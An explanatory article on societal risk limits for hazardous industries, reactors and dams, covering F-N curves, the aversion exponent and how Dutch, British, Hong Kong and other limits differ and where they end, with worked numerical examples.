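# Aversion to multi-fatality accidents in societal risk limits, and where those limits stop

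## How F-N curves, limit lines and the aversion exponent work

Societal risk limits cap how often a hazardous activity, such as a chemical plant, a dam or a nuclear reactor, may kill many people in a single accident. Safety regulators in several countries apply them alongside limits on the danger to any one person. A societal risk limit is usually a line on a graph, with an accident's death toll on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of such accidents on the vertical axis. The line's slope sets how much rarer an accident killing 1,000 people must be than one killing ten. Some regulators lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the rise in the death toll, while others lower it faster, and people have argued for decades about which approach is right.

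### One plant and three accidents

Suppose that a chemical plant can kill people in only three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0020 |
| Explosion | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.0004 |
| Toxic cloud | 300 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003 |

The last column adds up to 0.0027, which is the plant's expected (average) number of deaths per year. British regulators call this potential loss of life (PLL). It comes to about one death every 370 years.

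No single year will have 0.0027 deaths, and a plant that has only small fires could have the same average. Beninson and Lindell (1980), in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, illustrated the limits of such averages with figures from a German reactor study. One very severe accident had a probability of about 2 in 100 billion per reactor per year and would give the population a collective radiation dose of 420 million man-rem. The expected dose is therefore 0.008 man-rem a year, but the standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes spread around the average, is more than 200,000 times larger. Beninson and Lindell concluded that an expected value is a poor basis for comparing very rare events. They thought it far more useful for traffic accidents or common diseases, where the average is also close to what happens in a typical year.

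An F-N curve shows how often accidents of different sizes happen, which an average does not. F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, and the curve is easiest to build starting from the worst accident. F(N) is zero above N = 300. Only the toxic cloud kills more than 20 people, so F(N) is 0.000001 for every N from 21 to 300. For N from 3 to 20 the explosion counts as well, and F(N) rises to 0.000021. At N = 1 and N = 2 all three accidents count, which gives 0.001021. Drawn on logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies by ten, the curve is a staircase descending to the right. A real assessment has hundreds or thousands of scenarios, one for each combination of leak size, wind direction and time of day, so the steps are small enough to look like a smooth curve.

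The expected deaths are still in there. They equal F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on, up to the largest possible toll. The toxic cloud shows why: it kills 300 people, so its frequency appears in F(1), in F(2) and in every later term up to F(300), which is 300 times in all, and adding a frequency 300 times is the same as multiplying it by 300. For the whole plant the sum is

2 × 0.001021 + 18 × 0.000021 + 280 × 0.000001 = 0.0027,

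the figure in the table. Beninson and Lindell give the proof for continuous curves, where the area under the curve takes the place of the sum. The area has to be the one on ordinary axes, however. Logarithmic axes distort it, and nobody can judge expected deaths by looking at a published F-N graph.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills a given person, or a person at a given place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter on engineering risk, computes it as the probability of the accident times the probability of death if the accident happens. If the plant's toxic cloud would certainly reach a house but the fire and the explosion would not, someone who is always at home there faces a risk of 1 in a million a year, whether they have no neighbours or 299.

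Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, so it depends on how many people are near the hazard. A supermarket near a hazardous site is a standard example. Each shopper spends an hour a week inside and runs almost no individual risk, but the building is always full, and an accident at the site on any afternoon would be a disaster. A limit on individual risk would allow the supermarket, so regulators who worry about disasters also want a limit on societal risk.

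### The limit line

That second limit is a line that the hazard's F-N curve should not cross:

F(N) = C/N^α

The anchor constant C is the frequency that the line allows at N = 1, and it sets the line's height. On logarithmic axes, the formula becomes log F = log C − α log N. This is a straight line with slope −α, so the aversion exponent α sets its steepness.

With C set at 1 in 100 per year for both, the two common values of α compare as follows.

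| Deaths (N) | Allowed frequency, α = 1 | Allowed frequency, α = 2 | α = 2 is stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | no difference |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 times |

Each tenfold rise in the toll cuts the allowed frequency tenfold when α = 1 and a hundredfold when α = 2. TU Delft calls the first kind of line risk neutral and the second risk averse, as engineers commonly do. A steeper line is not always stricter, because the limit also depends on C. The two lines in the table start from the same C, but a regulator who pairs α = 2 with a high C can be more lenient about small accidents than one who pairs α = 1 with a low C.

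The invented plant meets the limit line with α = 1 but not the one with α = 2. Its curve comes closest to each line at the right-hand end of its steps, at 2, 20 and 300 deaths. With α = 1, the plant is well inside the limit at all three points. With α = 2, it is inside at 2 deaths and narrowly inside at 20. At 300 deaths, however, the limit is 0.01/90,000, or about 1 in 9 million a year, and the toxic cloud is nine times as frequent. To meet the α = 2 line, the operator must therefore spend money on reducing the risk of the toxic cloud, which accounts for only a ninth of the plant's expected deaths, but need not do anything about the fire, which accounts for three quarters.

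A limit line caps the F-N curve at each death toll separately, so it does not cap expected deaths, even when α = 1. A hazard's curve may touch the line at one point or along its whole length. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by Høj, a consulting engineer, shows two curves that both just meet the same line with α = 1, one with 0.01 expected deaths a year and the other with 0.075. Critics cite this gap when they call such limits inconsistent.

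Many limit lines also stop at a vertical or horizontal boundary. The vertical boundary, called a consequence cutoff, is a death toll at which the line ends. If the line for the invented plant ended at 100 deaths, the toxic cloud, which kills 300, would be either forbidden at any frequency or entirely unregulated, depending on the regulator. The graph alone is not enough to tell which. The horizontal boundary, called a probability floor, is a frequency below which the assessor leaves a scenario out. A floor at 1 in 500,000 would remove the toxic cloud from the assessment, and the plant would appear unable to kill more than 20 people.

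### Tolerable, acceptable and ALARP

In British practice, a risk below the limit line may still have to be reduced. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three regions. The top region is unacceptable ("intolerable" in older documents), and an activity there must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless the case is exceptional. Risks in the bottom, "broadly acceptable" region are about as small as those people ignore in daily life, and the regulator would not usually ask for further reductions. In the "tolerable" region between them, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In law, this means taking every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so an operator just under the upper boundary may have to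 spend heavily for a small gain. "Tolerable" is therefore weaker than "acceptable". HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) explains that people tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit and on the understanding that somebody keeps it under review. For individual risk to the public, HSE puts the upper boundary at 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower at 1 in a million a year. On an F-N graph, the boundaries become two limit lines, one above the other. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still links its decision-making to the 2001 framework.

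### The slope of a limit and the badness of an accident

The exponent α is part of a rule about accident frequencies. A separate number, the harm exponent γ, describes how bad an accident is once it has happened, so that an accident with N deaths does N^γ units of harm. If γ = 1, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and if γ = 2, it is as bad as a million of them.

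Writers on the subject often treat the line's exponent α and the harm exponent γ as interchangeable. This is valid if the hazard has only one possible accident, the case Beninson and Lindell consider, and the regulator wants frequency times harm to be the same for every just-permitted accident. The permitted frequency must then fall as 1/N^γ, which gives the line a slope of −γ. An accident exactly on a line of exponent α has frequency C/N^α and harm N^γ, so it contributes C × N^(γ−α) to yearly harm, which is constant only if γ = α.

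The same condition holds for a hazard whose curve runs along the whole line. Divide the death tolls into tenfold bands, from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and so on. Moving up one band has two effects:

- accidents become rarer by a factor of 10^α, because that is how the line falls;
- each accident becomes worse by a factor of 10^γ, because every toll is ten times larger.

The yearly harm therefore changes by a factor of 10^(γ−α) from each band to the next one up. If γ = α, the factor is 1 and every band contributes the same amount, α × C × ln 10. If α = 2 and γ = 1, each band contributes a tenth as much as the one below it, so a regulator enforcing the line limits large accidents to a far smaller share of the harm than small ones. If α = 1 and γ = 2, each band contributes ten times as much as the one below it.

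When α and γ are both 1, every band adds the same 2.3 × C expected deaths a year, so a line with no upper cutoff would permit an infinite number. Beninson and Lindell found a similar problem with straight-line criteria and noted that physical limits remove it in practice, since a reactor cannot release more iodine than it holds. The cutoff matters much less when α = 2 and γ = 1, because the upper bands add almost nothing.

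Høj treats α and γ as one number and starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With an exponent of 2, the value per death rises to 700 million francs in an accident that kills 100 and to 7 billion in one that kills 1,000. To justify that, the larger accident would have to do nearly 7 trillion francs of damage beyond the ordinary value of the lives lost. An exponent of 3 raises the figure to about 7,000 trillion, while Høj puts the whole world's yearly output at under 100 trillion. He concludes that anyone who thinks large accidents do extra damage should estimate that damage directly. This is an argument against a steep limit line only if the line is meant to represent harm. A regulator could hold γ at 1 and still choose α = 2, for instance because it distrusts the calculated frequencies of accidents that nobody has ever seen.

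### Attitudes to catastrophe

So far, "averse" has described a steep line. Economists use the word for a preference, which they define without reference to a line. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) compare risks that have the same expected deaths but differ in how widely the possible death tolls are spread. A change that moves probability from the middle of the distribution towards its ends without changing the average is called a mean-preserving spread.

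Their example is a trip by the US president and vice president, who must both attend a ceremony and can fly together or apart. Suppose each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash. If they share a plane, both die with probability 0.001 and otherwise both live. If they take separate planes, exactly one dies with probability 0.001998, and both die with probability 0.000001. Expected deaths are 0.002 either way. Flying together makes it a thousand times more likely that both die, but nearly halves the chance that anyone dies.

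Someone who prefers the separate planes is catastrophe averse, which means preferring death tolls that vary less when the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who is catastrophe accepting prefers a small chance of many deaths to a larger chance of few, and someone who is catastrophe neutral is indifferent between the two. Rheinberger and Treich compare the presidential flight with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which catastrophe acceptance seems natural. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a fatal defect, but no one knows which. If each takes a different plane, one of them certainly dies. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that all survive and a 1 in 4 chance that all die. The expected loss is one life in both cases, and Schelling thought the family should fly together because there would then almost certainly be nobody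 left to grieve.

Aversion corresponds to γ above 1, and acceptance to γ below 1. When γ is above 1, harm rises faster than the toll, so a wider spread of possible tolls with the same average raises the expected harm. With γ = 2, the shared presidential flight has an expected harm of 0.004 and the separate flights about 0.002, so separate planes are better. With γ = 1, the two plans tie. With γ = ½, the shared flight is better, at about 0.0014 against 0.002. The exponent α does not directly express either attitude, because a limit line sets what an operator is permitted to do and does not rank the options that pass.

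Under this definition, one distribution is more catastrophic than another only if every harm function that curves upward ranks it as worse, and many pairs of hazards cannot be ranked this way. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is a cruder test that can rank any two hazards. A mean-preserving spread always increases variance, but a larger variance does not always indicate such a spread. Engineers have used the cruder test anyway. According to TU Delft, a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national cap on the sum of expected deaths and three standard deviations. Suppose one installation has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100. Both have 0.01 expected deaths per year, but they score about 0.3 and 3 on the committee's measure, so the second uses about ten times as much of the allowance.

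### From Farmer's curve to the first regulatory lines

Limit lines came from nuclear engineering. At a symposium in Vienna in 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British reactor safety specialist, proposed judging reactors by the probabilities of their accidents and drew a limit line for doing so. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), the horizontal axis showed the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released, in curies, rather than deaths. The line had a slope of −1.5, so a very large release had to contribute less to the total risk than a small one. Farmer also suggested an overall goal of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. Later British papers reworked the line and gave it a slope of −1, which is how Beninson and Lindell drew it in 1980.

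Specialists continued to disagree about what the line had limited. Beninson and Lindell thought it made sense only as a limit on a cumulative curve, which shows the frequency of releases of a given size or larger, and suspected that its shape came from a confusion with rules for single accidents. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) classed it as a density, meaning a frequency per unit of release. The difference matters because a cumulative limit with a slope of −1.5 is averse to large releases (α = 1.5), whereas a density with the same slope adds up to a cumulative curve with a slope of only −0.5, which is lenient towards them. By Griesmeyer and Okrent's account, Farmer had used the line to judge accidents one at a time, and on that evidence neither reading quite fits the original.

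The measure changed from curies to deaths within about a decade. In 1978 and 1979 G. H. Kinchin, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority's safety directorate, proposed limits on the frequency of accidents by the number of people they killed, with one line for immediate deaths and a less strict one for deaths from cancer years later. He set the height of the line for immediate deaths so that 100 reactors, his assumed total for Britain, would together be about as dangerous as meteorites.

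British regulators based their limit line on Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations stood close to a town. HSE studied the risk, Parliament debated the reports, and ministers judged that after improvements the risk was just tolerable. A government advisory committee studying the transport of dangerous substances then used that judgement to set a limit. According to the 1992 revision of HSE's nuclear document, the committee drew a line with a slope of −1 through one point, 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, and deliberately added nothing for aversion to large tolls. It drew a second line a thousand times lower to mark negligible risk. Dutch regulators set α at 2 in their line for similar industrial installations.

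## National limits on large accidents and the death tolls at which they end

The Dutch limit for hazardous industrial sites is stricter than the British one, and the gap widens as the death toll rises. For accidents that kill at least one person, the Dutch line allows a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year and the British line 1 in 100. For accidents that kill 1,000 or more, the Dutch line allows 1 in a billion a year and the British line 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Regulators also differ in what they do about a site that breaks the limit and in the death toll at which the limit ends, and few of them explain their choice of that toll.

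### The Dutch line and what replaced it

The Dutch line is F(N) = 0.001/N², and it applies to each site separately. TU Delft attributes the slope to public aversion to accidents with many deaths, although engineers have also derived the square from a national cap on the spread of death tolls. Dutch law calls societal risk "group risk" and counts only accidents that kill ten or more people, so the line begins at ten deaths and a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. For transport routes and pipelines, assessors calculate group risk per kilometre, so a longer route may carry a higher total risk.

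An authority could approve a site above the line if it gave its reasons, because the line was never a legal maximum. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials from a national network of safety specialists, describes it as an "orienting value" and notes that municipalities had some freedom in handling group risk. According to TU Delft, an authority also had to give reasons for approving a site below the line. By contrast, the individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year for homes and other vulnerable buildings is binding.

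Nobody can check a frequency of 1 in a billion a year against experience, so the Dutch standardised the calculation. The Danish EPA's 2009 review of practice in several European countries, *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, reports that Dutch officials cared more about comparable results than about results that were correct in absolute terms. From 2008, every site had to use the same software. It relied on generic failure rates, so installing extra safety equipment did not lower a company's calculated risk.

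The line lost its official status on 1 January 2024, when the Environment and Planning Act took effect. The new rules no longer prescribe an F-N curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet for the Dutch fire and emergency services. The Dutch government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), the decree that contains the detailed rules, still requires an authority to take into account the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people. The authority can calculate that chance or ask the company to do so, but it no longer has to do either.

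The alternative is to map "attention areas" around the hazard, one each for fire, explosion and toxic gas, where an accident could kill people who are indoors. The fire area, for example, extends to where heat radiation has fallen to 10 kilowatts per square metre. An authority that wants to allow homes or a hospital inside an attention area must weigh the group risk and consider protective measures, but there is no national limit on group risk for it to apply.

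The government acted for reasons that had little to do with the slope. According to LPVL, an evaluation had found that the F-N curve did not match how administrators and citizens think about risk, and that safety came up too late in the planning of new buildings. In the notes to its 2026 draft decree, *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, the infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat) adds that the "abstract curve" ignored some useful measures. For example, turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard, or giving ambulances a better approach road, might save lives without changing the calculated group risk.

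The new method also has cutoffs, but they are distances instead of death tolls. For planning decisions, the attention area for toxic gas stops 1,500 metres from the source, even if the calculated danger extends further. A company applying for a permit must still report the full distance. The ministry's draft would set a fixed distance of 300 metres along the main roads, railways and waterways that carry dangerous goods. Under the earlier rules, the zone in which planners had to consider toxic releases from transport could extend for several kilometres. Distance cutoffs also limit the death tolls that planners consider, because a gas cloud that travels for kilometres can reach many more people than one that disperses within 300 metres.

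Some authorities have kept the old approach. Provincie Zuid-Holland, the province that includes Rotterdam, wrote an orientation value for group risk into its own policy rules under the new Act. Its previous rules had referred to national legislation instead.

### Britain's single point

In its 2001 framework, HSE proposed a single point instead of a line: an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this point on the same judgement about Canvey Island that the advisory committee had used to draw its line through 500 deaths at that frequency. HSE's point is therefore ten times stricter than the committee's line, and HSE did not explain the difference when it set the criterion.

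The point covers a whole "major industrial activity", which could be all of one company's chemical units at one location, an entire cross-country pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. A British pipeline therefore gets one allowance however long it is, whereas a Dutch one gets an allowance for every kilometre. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also described its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. For other death tolls, it referred readers to a separate discussion of how to extrapolate.

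HSE made the extrapolation later, in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn set of instructions for inspectors who assess safety reports under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. The guidance places the 2001 point on a line with a slope of −1, which sets the anchor constant C at 50/5,000, or 0.01, and gives the line F(N) = 0.01/N. HSE gives no argument for the slope beyond noting that its risk assessment policy unit had confirmed it.

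A site above the line does not have to close. HSE renamed the region above it from "intolerable" to "uncomfortably high" and said its policy was not to enforce risk reduction where societal risk was the only problem. Companies were to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until old plant needed replacing. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, suggest that HSE changed the name because of this policy. They add that none of these criteria is law, but inspectors usually expect a company with its own criteria to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's.

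The closer a site's societal risk is to the upper boundary, the more thorough its risk assessment must be, and the more the company may have to spend for each death it prevents. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became grossly disproportionate. On those figures, a company near the boundary might have to spend up to £16.5 million per expected death prevented.

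The limit applies to the whole site, so companies must also divide it among their possible accidents. Stanley and colleagues, who work for a risk consultancy, suggest that an existing site aim for a tenth of HSE's limit, the middle of the tolerable region. They then divide by ten again, assuming that a typical site has about ten possible accidents of similar size. Their target for any single accident that kills ten people is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year, while HSE's line allows 1 in 1,000 for all accidents of that size or larger combined.

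### The cutoff inside HSE's figures

HSE's guidance gives no death toll at which its line ends, but one can be worked out. After research questioned the use of extra weights for large accidents, HSE switched to having inspectors judge sites mainly by their expected deaths instead of their full F-N curves. It therefore had to convert each boundary line into a single number, and gave 75,000 for the upper boundary and 520 for the lower one, without stating a unit in the text.

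The conversion requires a cutoff. Expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over every toll, so for a site whose curve runs exactly along the upper line they are

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/M),

where M is the largest death toll included. The sum in brackets grows without limit as M rises, though very slowly, so HSE could not have reached any figure without choosing an M.

If M is 1,000, the bracket is 7.485 and the expected deaths are 0.07485 a year, or 74,850 per million years, which rounds to 75,000. The match also shows that the unit is deaths per million years, since 75,000 deaths a year from one site would make no sense. The upper boundary is therefore about one death every 13 years.

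HSE assumed that the lower boundary lies two orders of magnitude below the upper one, so the lower line should be F(N) = 0.0001/N. With M at 1,000, this line gives 750 deaths per million years, a hundredth of 75,000 but well above HSE's figure of 520. With M at 100, the bracket is 5.187 and the line gives 519, which nearly matches HSE's figure. The upper line therefore appears to end at 1,000 deaths and the lower one at 100.

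| Boundary | C | Sum stopped at 100 deaths | Sum stopped at 1,000 deaths | HSE's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.01 | 51,900 | 74,900 | 75,000 |
| Lower | 0.0001 | 519 | 749 | 520 |

This is a reconstruction, and HSE does not describe its method, but its figures leave little room for other cutoffs. If HSE rounded its upper figure to the nearest thousand, M must lie between about 965 and 1,070 for the upper line. If it rounded the lower figure to the nearest ten, M must lie between about 96 and 107 for the lower line. HSE also converted the lines into an older index that gave extra weight to large accidents, and got about 500,000 and 2,000, which differ by a factor of 250. Its figures for expected deaths differ by a factor of 144. Both factors would be 100 if the two parallel lines, which are a hundredfold apart, ended at the same death toll. A lower line that ended at a smaller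 death toll would make both factors larger, and would raise the weighted one more, because leaving out the largest accidents matters more when they carry more weight.

It is unclear why the lower line ends at 100 deaths. At that point it reaches 1 in a million a year, the frequency HSE treats as broadly acceptable for individual risk, so perhaps HSE saw no reason to go lower.

The choice of M affected how strict the test was. Had HSE continued the upper line to a million deaths, the boundary would have been about 144,000 instead of 75,000, and a site could have had nearly twice as many expected deaths. Extending the line to cover larger accidents therefore makes the test more lenient, whereas someone worried about catastrophes would want it to be stricter.

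A test of expected deaths also permits accident frequencies that the line forbids. If a site's only possible accident would kill 50 people, the site stays within 75,000 deaths per million years as long as the accident happens less often than once in 667 years. The 2001 criterion sets the limit at once in 5,000 years. If the accident would kill 10,000 people instead, the test allows it about once in 133,000 years, whereas the line, if extended that far, would allow it once in a million. The cutoff at 1,000 deaths helped to set the boundary, but inspectors do not apply the cutoff when they compare a site with that boundary. HSE cautioned that the inputs were very uncertain and that inspectors should read the results as a rough indication.

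### Hong Kong's vertical line

Hong Kong's limit has an explicit cutoff at 1,000 deaths. It applies to "potentially hazardous installations", such as chlorine stores of ten tonnes or more at water treatment works, many of which are close to dense housing. The upper line starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for one death and falls in inverse proportion to the toll, reaching 1 in a million a year at 1,000 deaths, where it drops vertically to 1 in a billion a year. The Hong Kong Planning Department says the vertical section is meant to avoid disasters with more than 1,000 deaths, but does not say why it chose that number.

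Hong Kong's government introduced the guidelines on an interim basis in 1988, adopted them formally in 1993 and added them to its planning standards in 1994, according to *The Environment*, an official account of its policies. An earlier edition of *The Environment* calls the approach "risk aversion", meaning that the acceptable frequency falls as the potential consequences rise. Every limit line does that, including those that engineers call risk neutral. Hong Kong's line has a slope of −1 up to 1,000 deaths, which gives larger accidents no extra weight. It is risk averse in the stricter sense only at 1,000 deaths, where it becomes vertical.

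Because of the vertical section, a small rise in the possible death toll can make a plant unacceptable even if the plant itself is as safe as before. Suppose that a gas leak with a frequency of 1 in 5 million a year could kill 900 people. It is inside the limit, which is about 1 in 900,000 a year at that toll. If a new housing block raises the possible toll to 1,100, the limit drops to 1 in a billion and the same leak is 200 times too frequent.

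Anyone proposing a development that would bring more people near an installation must submit the plan to a government committee, which normally refuses large developments. If an existing installation exceeds the guidelines, the committee considers ways to reduce the risk, such as rezoning the land, stopping uncommitted public housing projects, moving the equipment that might leak or refusing a licence to store more of the substance. The government can depart from the guidelines.

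### Other limits for industry, reactors and dams

Flanders uses the same slope as the old Dutch line but allows ten times the frequency, or 1 in 10,000 a year at ten deaths. Switzerland's criteria for hazardous sites begin at ten deaths, and the frequency they allow also falls with the square of the death toll.

France uses a table instead of a line, but it works in much the same way. Inspectors assign each accident a frequency class and a severity class, and successive classes differ by about a factor of ten. The Danish EPA converted the table into slopes. The boundary of the acceptable region has a slope of 2 throughout. The boundary of the unacceptable region has a slope of 1 up to the "catastrophic" class and 2 only in the last step, from "catastrophic" to "disastrous", so it reflects aversion only to the largest accidents.

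Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has a target for each site that covers all accidents killing 100 or more people, including those who die of cancer years later. The upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million, but neither is a legal limit. At 100 deaths, the upper level is ten times stricter than HSE's line for chemical sites. It stays the same for larger death tolls, while HSE's line tightens, and the two are equal at 1,000 deaths.

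Dam regulators have had to consider higher tolls, because a large dam above a city can kill many thousands. In its 2003 guidelines, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams, a professional body, drew a line with a slope of −1 for existing dams, from 1 in 1,000 a year at one death to 1 in 100,000 at 100 deaths. Beyond 100 deaths the line was horizontal, so a dam that could kill 10,000 people faced the same limit as one that could kill 100. In its 2014 policy, the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted a line with the same starting height and slope, but continued it to 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths. For dams that could kill more people, the Corps replaced the line with a review of each dam's risks and benefits.

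The table gives the highest frequency that each limit allows for accidents with at least the stated number of deaths.

| Limit | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, industrial sites (before 2024) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | No cutoff in the formula; assessors leave out very rare accidents |
| Flanders, industrial sites | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | Danish EPA gives no end point |
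| Britain, industrial sites | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 deaths, by calculation |
| Hong Kong, industrial sites | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | Ban above 1,000 deaths, down to 1 in 1 billion |
| Britain, nuclear sites | No target | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Flat from 100 deaths, with no upper end |
| Australia, existing dams (2003) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Flat from 100 deaths |
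| US Army Corps of Engineers, existing dams (2014) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | Individual review above 1,000 deaths |

Each of these limits applies to a single site or dam. A country with 100 industrial sites exactly on the British line could expect an accident with 1,000 or more deaths about once in 1,000 years, compared with about once in 10 million years if the sites were on the Dutch line.

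### What happens beyond the end

Larger accidents are treated very differently depending on whether a limit ends in a ban, at a probability floor or at the edge of the graph.

Hong Kong's guidelines partially ban accidents with more than 1,000 deaths. Such accidents are unacceptable if they are more frequent than 1 in a billion per year. Below that frequency, the guidelines set no limit on the death toll.

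On the Dutch line, a probability floor takes the place of a cutoff. Danish EPA gives 1 in 100 million a year as the lowest frequency that the Dutch calculation manual considers, and the line falls to that frequency at 316 deaths. If a possible accident would kill more than 316 people, it is either rarer than the floor, and the assessor leaves it out, or more frequent, and it breaks the limit. The formula continues to 1,000 deaths and beyond, but above 316 it makes no difference to the result. When LPVL described the new attention areas in 2020, the areas had a floor of 1 in a billion a year, and officials were discussing whether to raise it to 1 in 100 million.

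The same floor would affect other countries' lines only at much higher death tolls. The Flemish line falls to 1 in 100 million at 1,000 deaths, Hong Kong's would reach that level at 100,000 if it continued without the ban, and the British line would reach it at a million. A floor that hardly matters for a line with a slope of −1 can therefore cut off a steeper one within the range of accidents that have happened.

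Germany excludes large accidents without using frequencies. Its assessors calculate safety distances from defined reference accidents, and the rules leave out anything larger, such as the collapse of a whole tank. The Danish EPA objects that relying only on representative accidents amounts to denying that worse ones can occur.

Britain's line for industrial sites belongs to the last group, where the graph just ends. Stanley and colleagues draw it from 1 to 1,000 deaths, the same range that HSE's figures imply, and HSE neither bans larger accidents nor exempts them. Larger accidents are still technically subject to a limit, because F(N) is cumulative. An accident that kills 50,000 counts towards F(1,000), and a site on the line may have accidents that kill at least 1,000 no more often than once in 100,000 years. Ending the line therefore has the same effect as the horizontal line for Australian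 dams. The limit stops tightening, and all larger accidents share the frequency allowed at the last point.

Regulators may have left the end points of their limits vague because these rarely mattered. The Danish EPA considered making the slope steeper above 500 to 1,000 deaths, where emergency services could no longer cope and the local community might never recover. It concluded that the change would hardly affect which sites got approval, since a site that breaks a limit usually does so in the middle of its curve. It also found no specific argument for a slope of exactly 2, because nobody could quantify the reasons for a steep line.

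## The case for stricter limits on large accidents

Supporters of a steep limit line give four reasons for it. Society, like a householder who buys insurance, should pay something to avoid a wide spread of outcomes. A large accident can leave a community unable to recover. The public and its representatives react more strongly to one disaster than to the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents, and regulators answer to them. Finally, estimates are least reliable for rare large accidents, so a prudent regulator leaves a margin. Even if one of these reasons is right, it may not justify the Dutch slope of 2. It could instead support a different slope, a steep line only above some death toll, or another kind of rule.

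### Paying to avoid a wide spread of outcomes

Householders pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire, because premiums also cover the insurer's costs and profit. Paying the extra makes sense if an uninsured fire would ruin them. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, applies the same reasoning to floods. If everyone could buy full cover at a premium equal to the average loss, the government could safely count flood losses at their average. Nobody can buy such cover against a large Dutch flood, partly because one flood would lead to a huge number of claims at once. The risk to people behind the dikes is therefore worse for them than the average loss suggests, and a cost-benefit analysis based on averages gives them too little protection.

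The Dutch flood committee's cap on expected deaths plus three standard deviations applies this idea to loss of life:

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths an activity causes nationwide per year, σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly number of deaths, and k is 3. The policy factor β makes the allowance larger for activities that people choose freely and benefit from. TU Delft gives values of 100 for mountaineering, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for a factory. These are based on accident statistics and the assumption that a society accepts the death rates it lives with.

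The standard deviation penalises large accidents. If a site has only one possible accident, with yearly probability p and exactly N deaths, then E = pN and σ² = p(1−p)N². (TU Delft prints the second formula without the square on the N.) The two installations compared earlier each have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the one whose accident kills one person and 1.0 for the one whose accident kills 100.

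The committee's rule applies to a country, whereas a limit line applies to a site. TU Delft takes the formula connecting them from a 1998 paper by Vrijling and colleagues but does not show the derivation. Suppose the country has N_A identical, independent sites, each with one possible accident.

1. The variances of independent sites add up. Since p is tiny, 1−p is almost 1, and the national standard deviation is N√(N_A × p).
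2. Expected deaths are small beside three standard deviations, so they can be dropped. The rule becomes kN√(N_A × p) ≤ 100β.
3. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≤ C/N², where C = (100β/(k√N_A))².

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C is (3/(3 × 31.6))², or 0.001, which gives the Dutch line, F(N) = 0.001/N². Dropping the expected deaths makes little difference except at the smallest tolls. For sites exactly on the line, three standard deviations equal the full allowance of 3 at every toll, and expected deaths add 1/N. The total is therefore a third over the allowance at one death but only 3% over at ten.

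The slope of 2 comes from the squaring in the last step, which is needed because the committee measured spread by the standard deviation. The slope does not depend on how much anyone dislikes spread, since doubling k, which TU Delft calls the risk aversion index, divides C by four but leaves the slope unchanged. If the committee had used the cube root of the third moment, a measure more sensitive to extreme outcomes, the same steps would have given a slope of 3.

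The match with the Dutch line also depends on the inputs. TU Delft's own value of β for factories is 0.01, which would make the line nine times stricter. The derivation assumes that each site has only one possible accident. If the curves of all 1,000 sites ran along the whole line from one death to 1,000, the national total would be about 12.6, more than four times the allowance.

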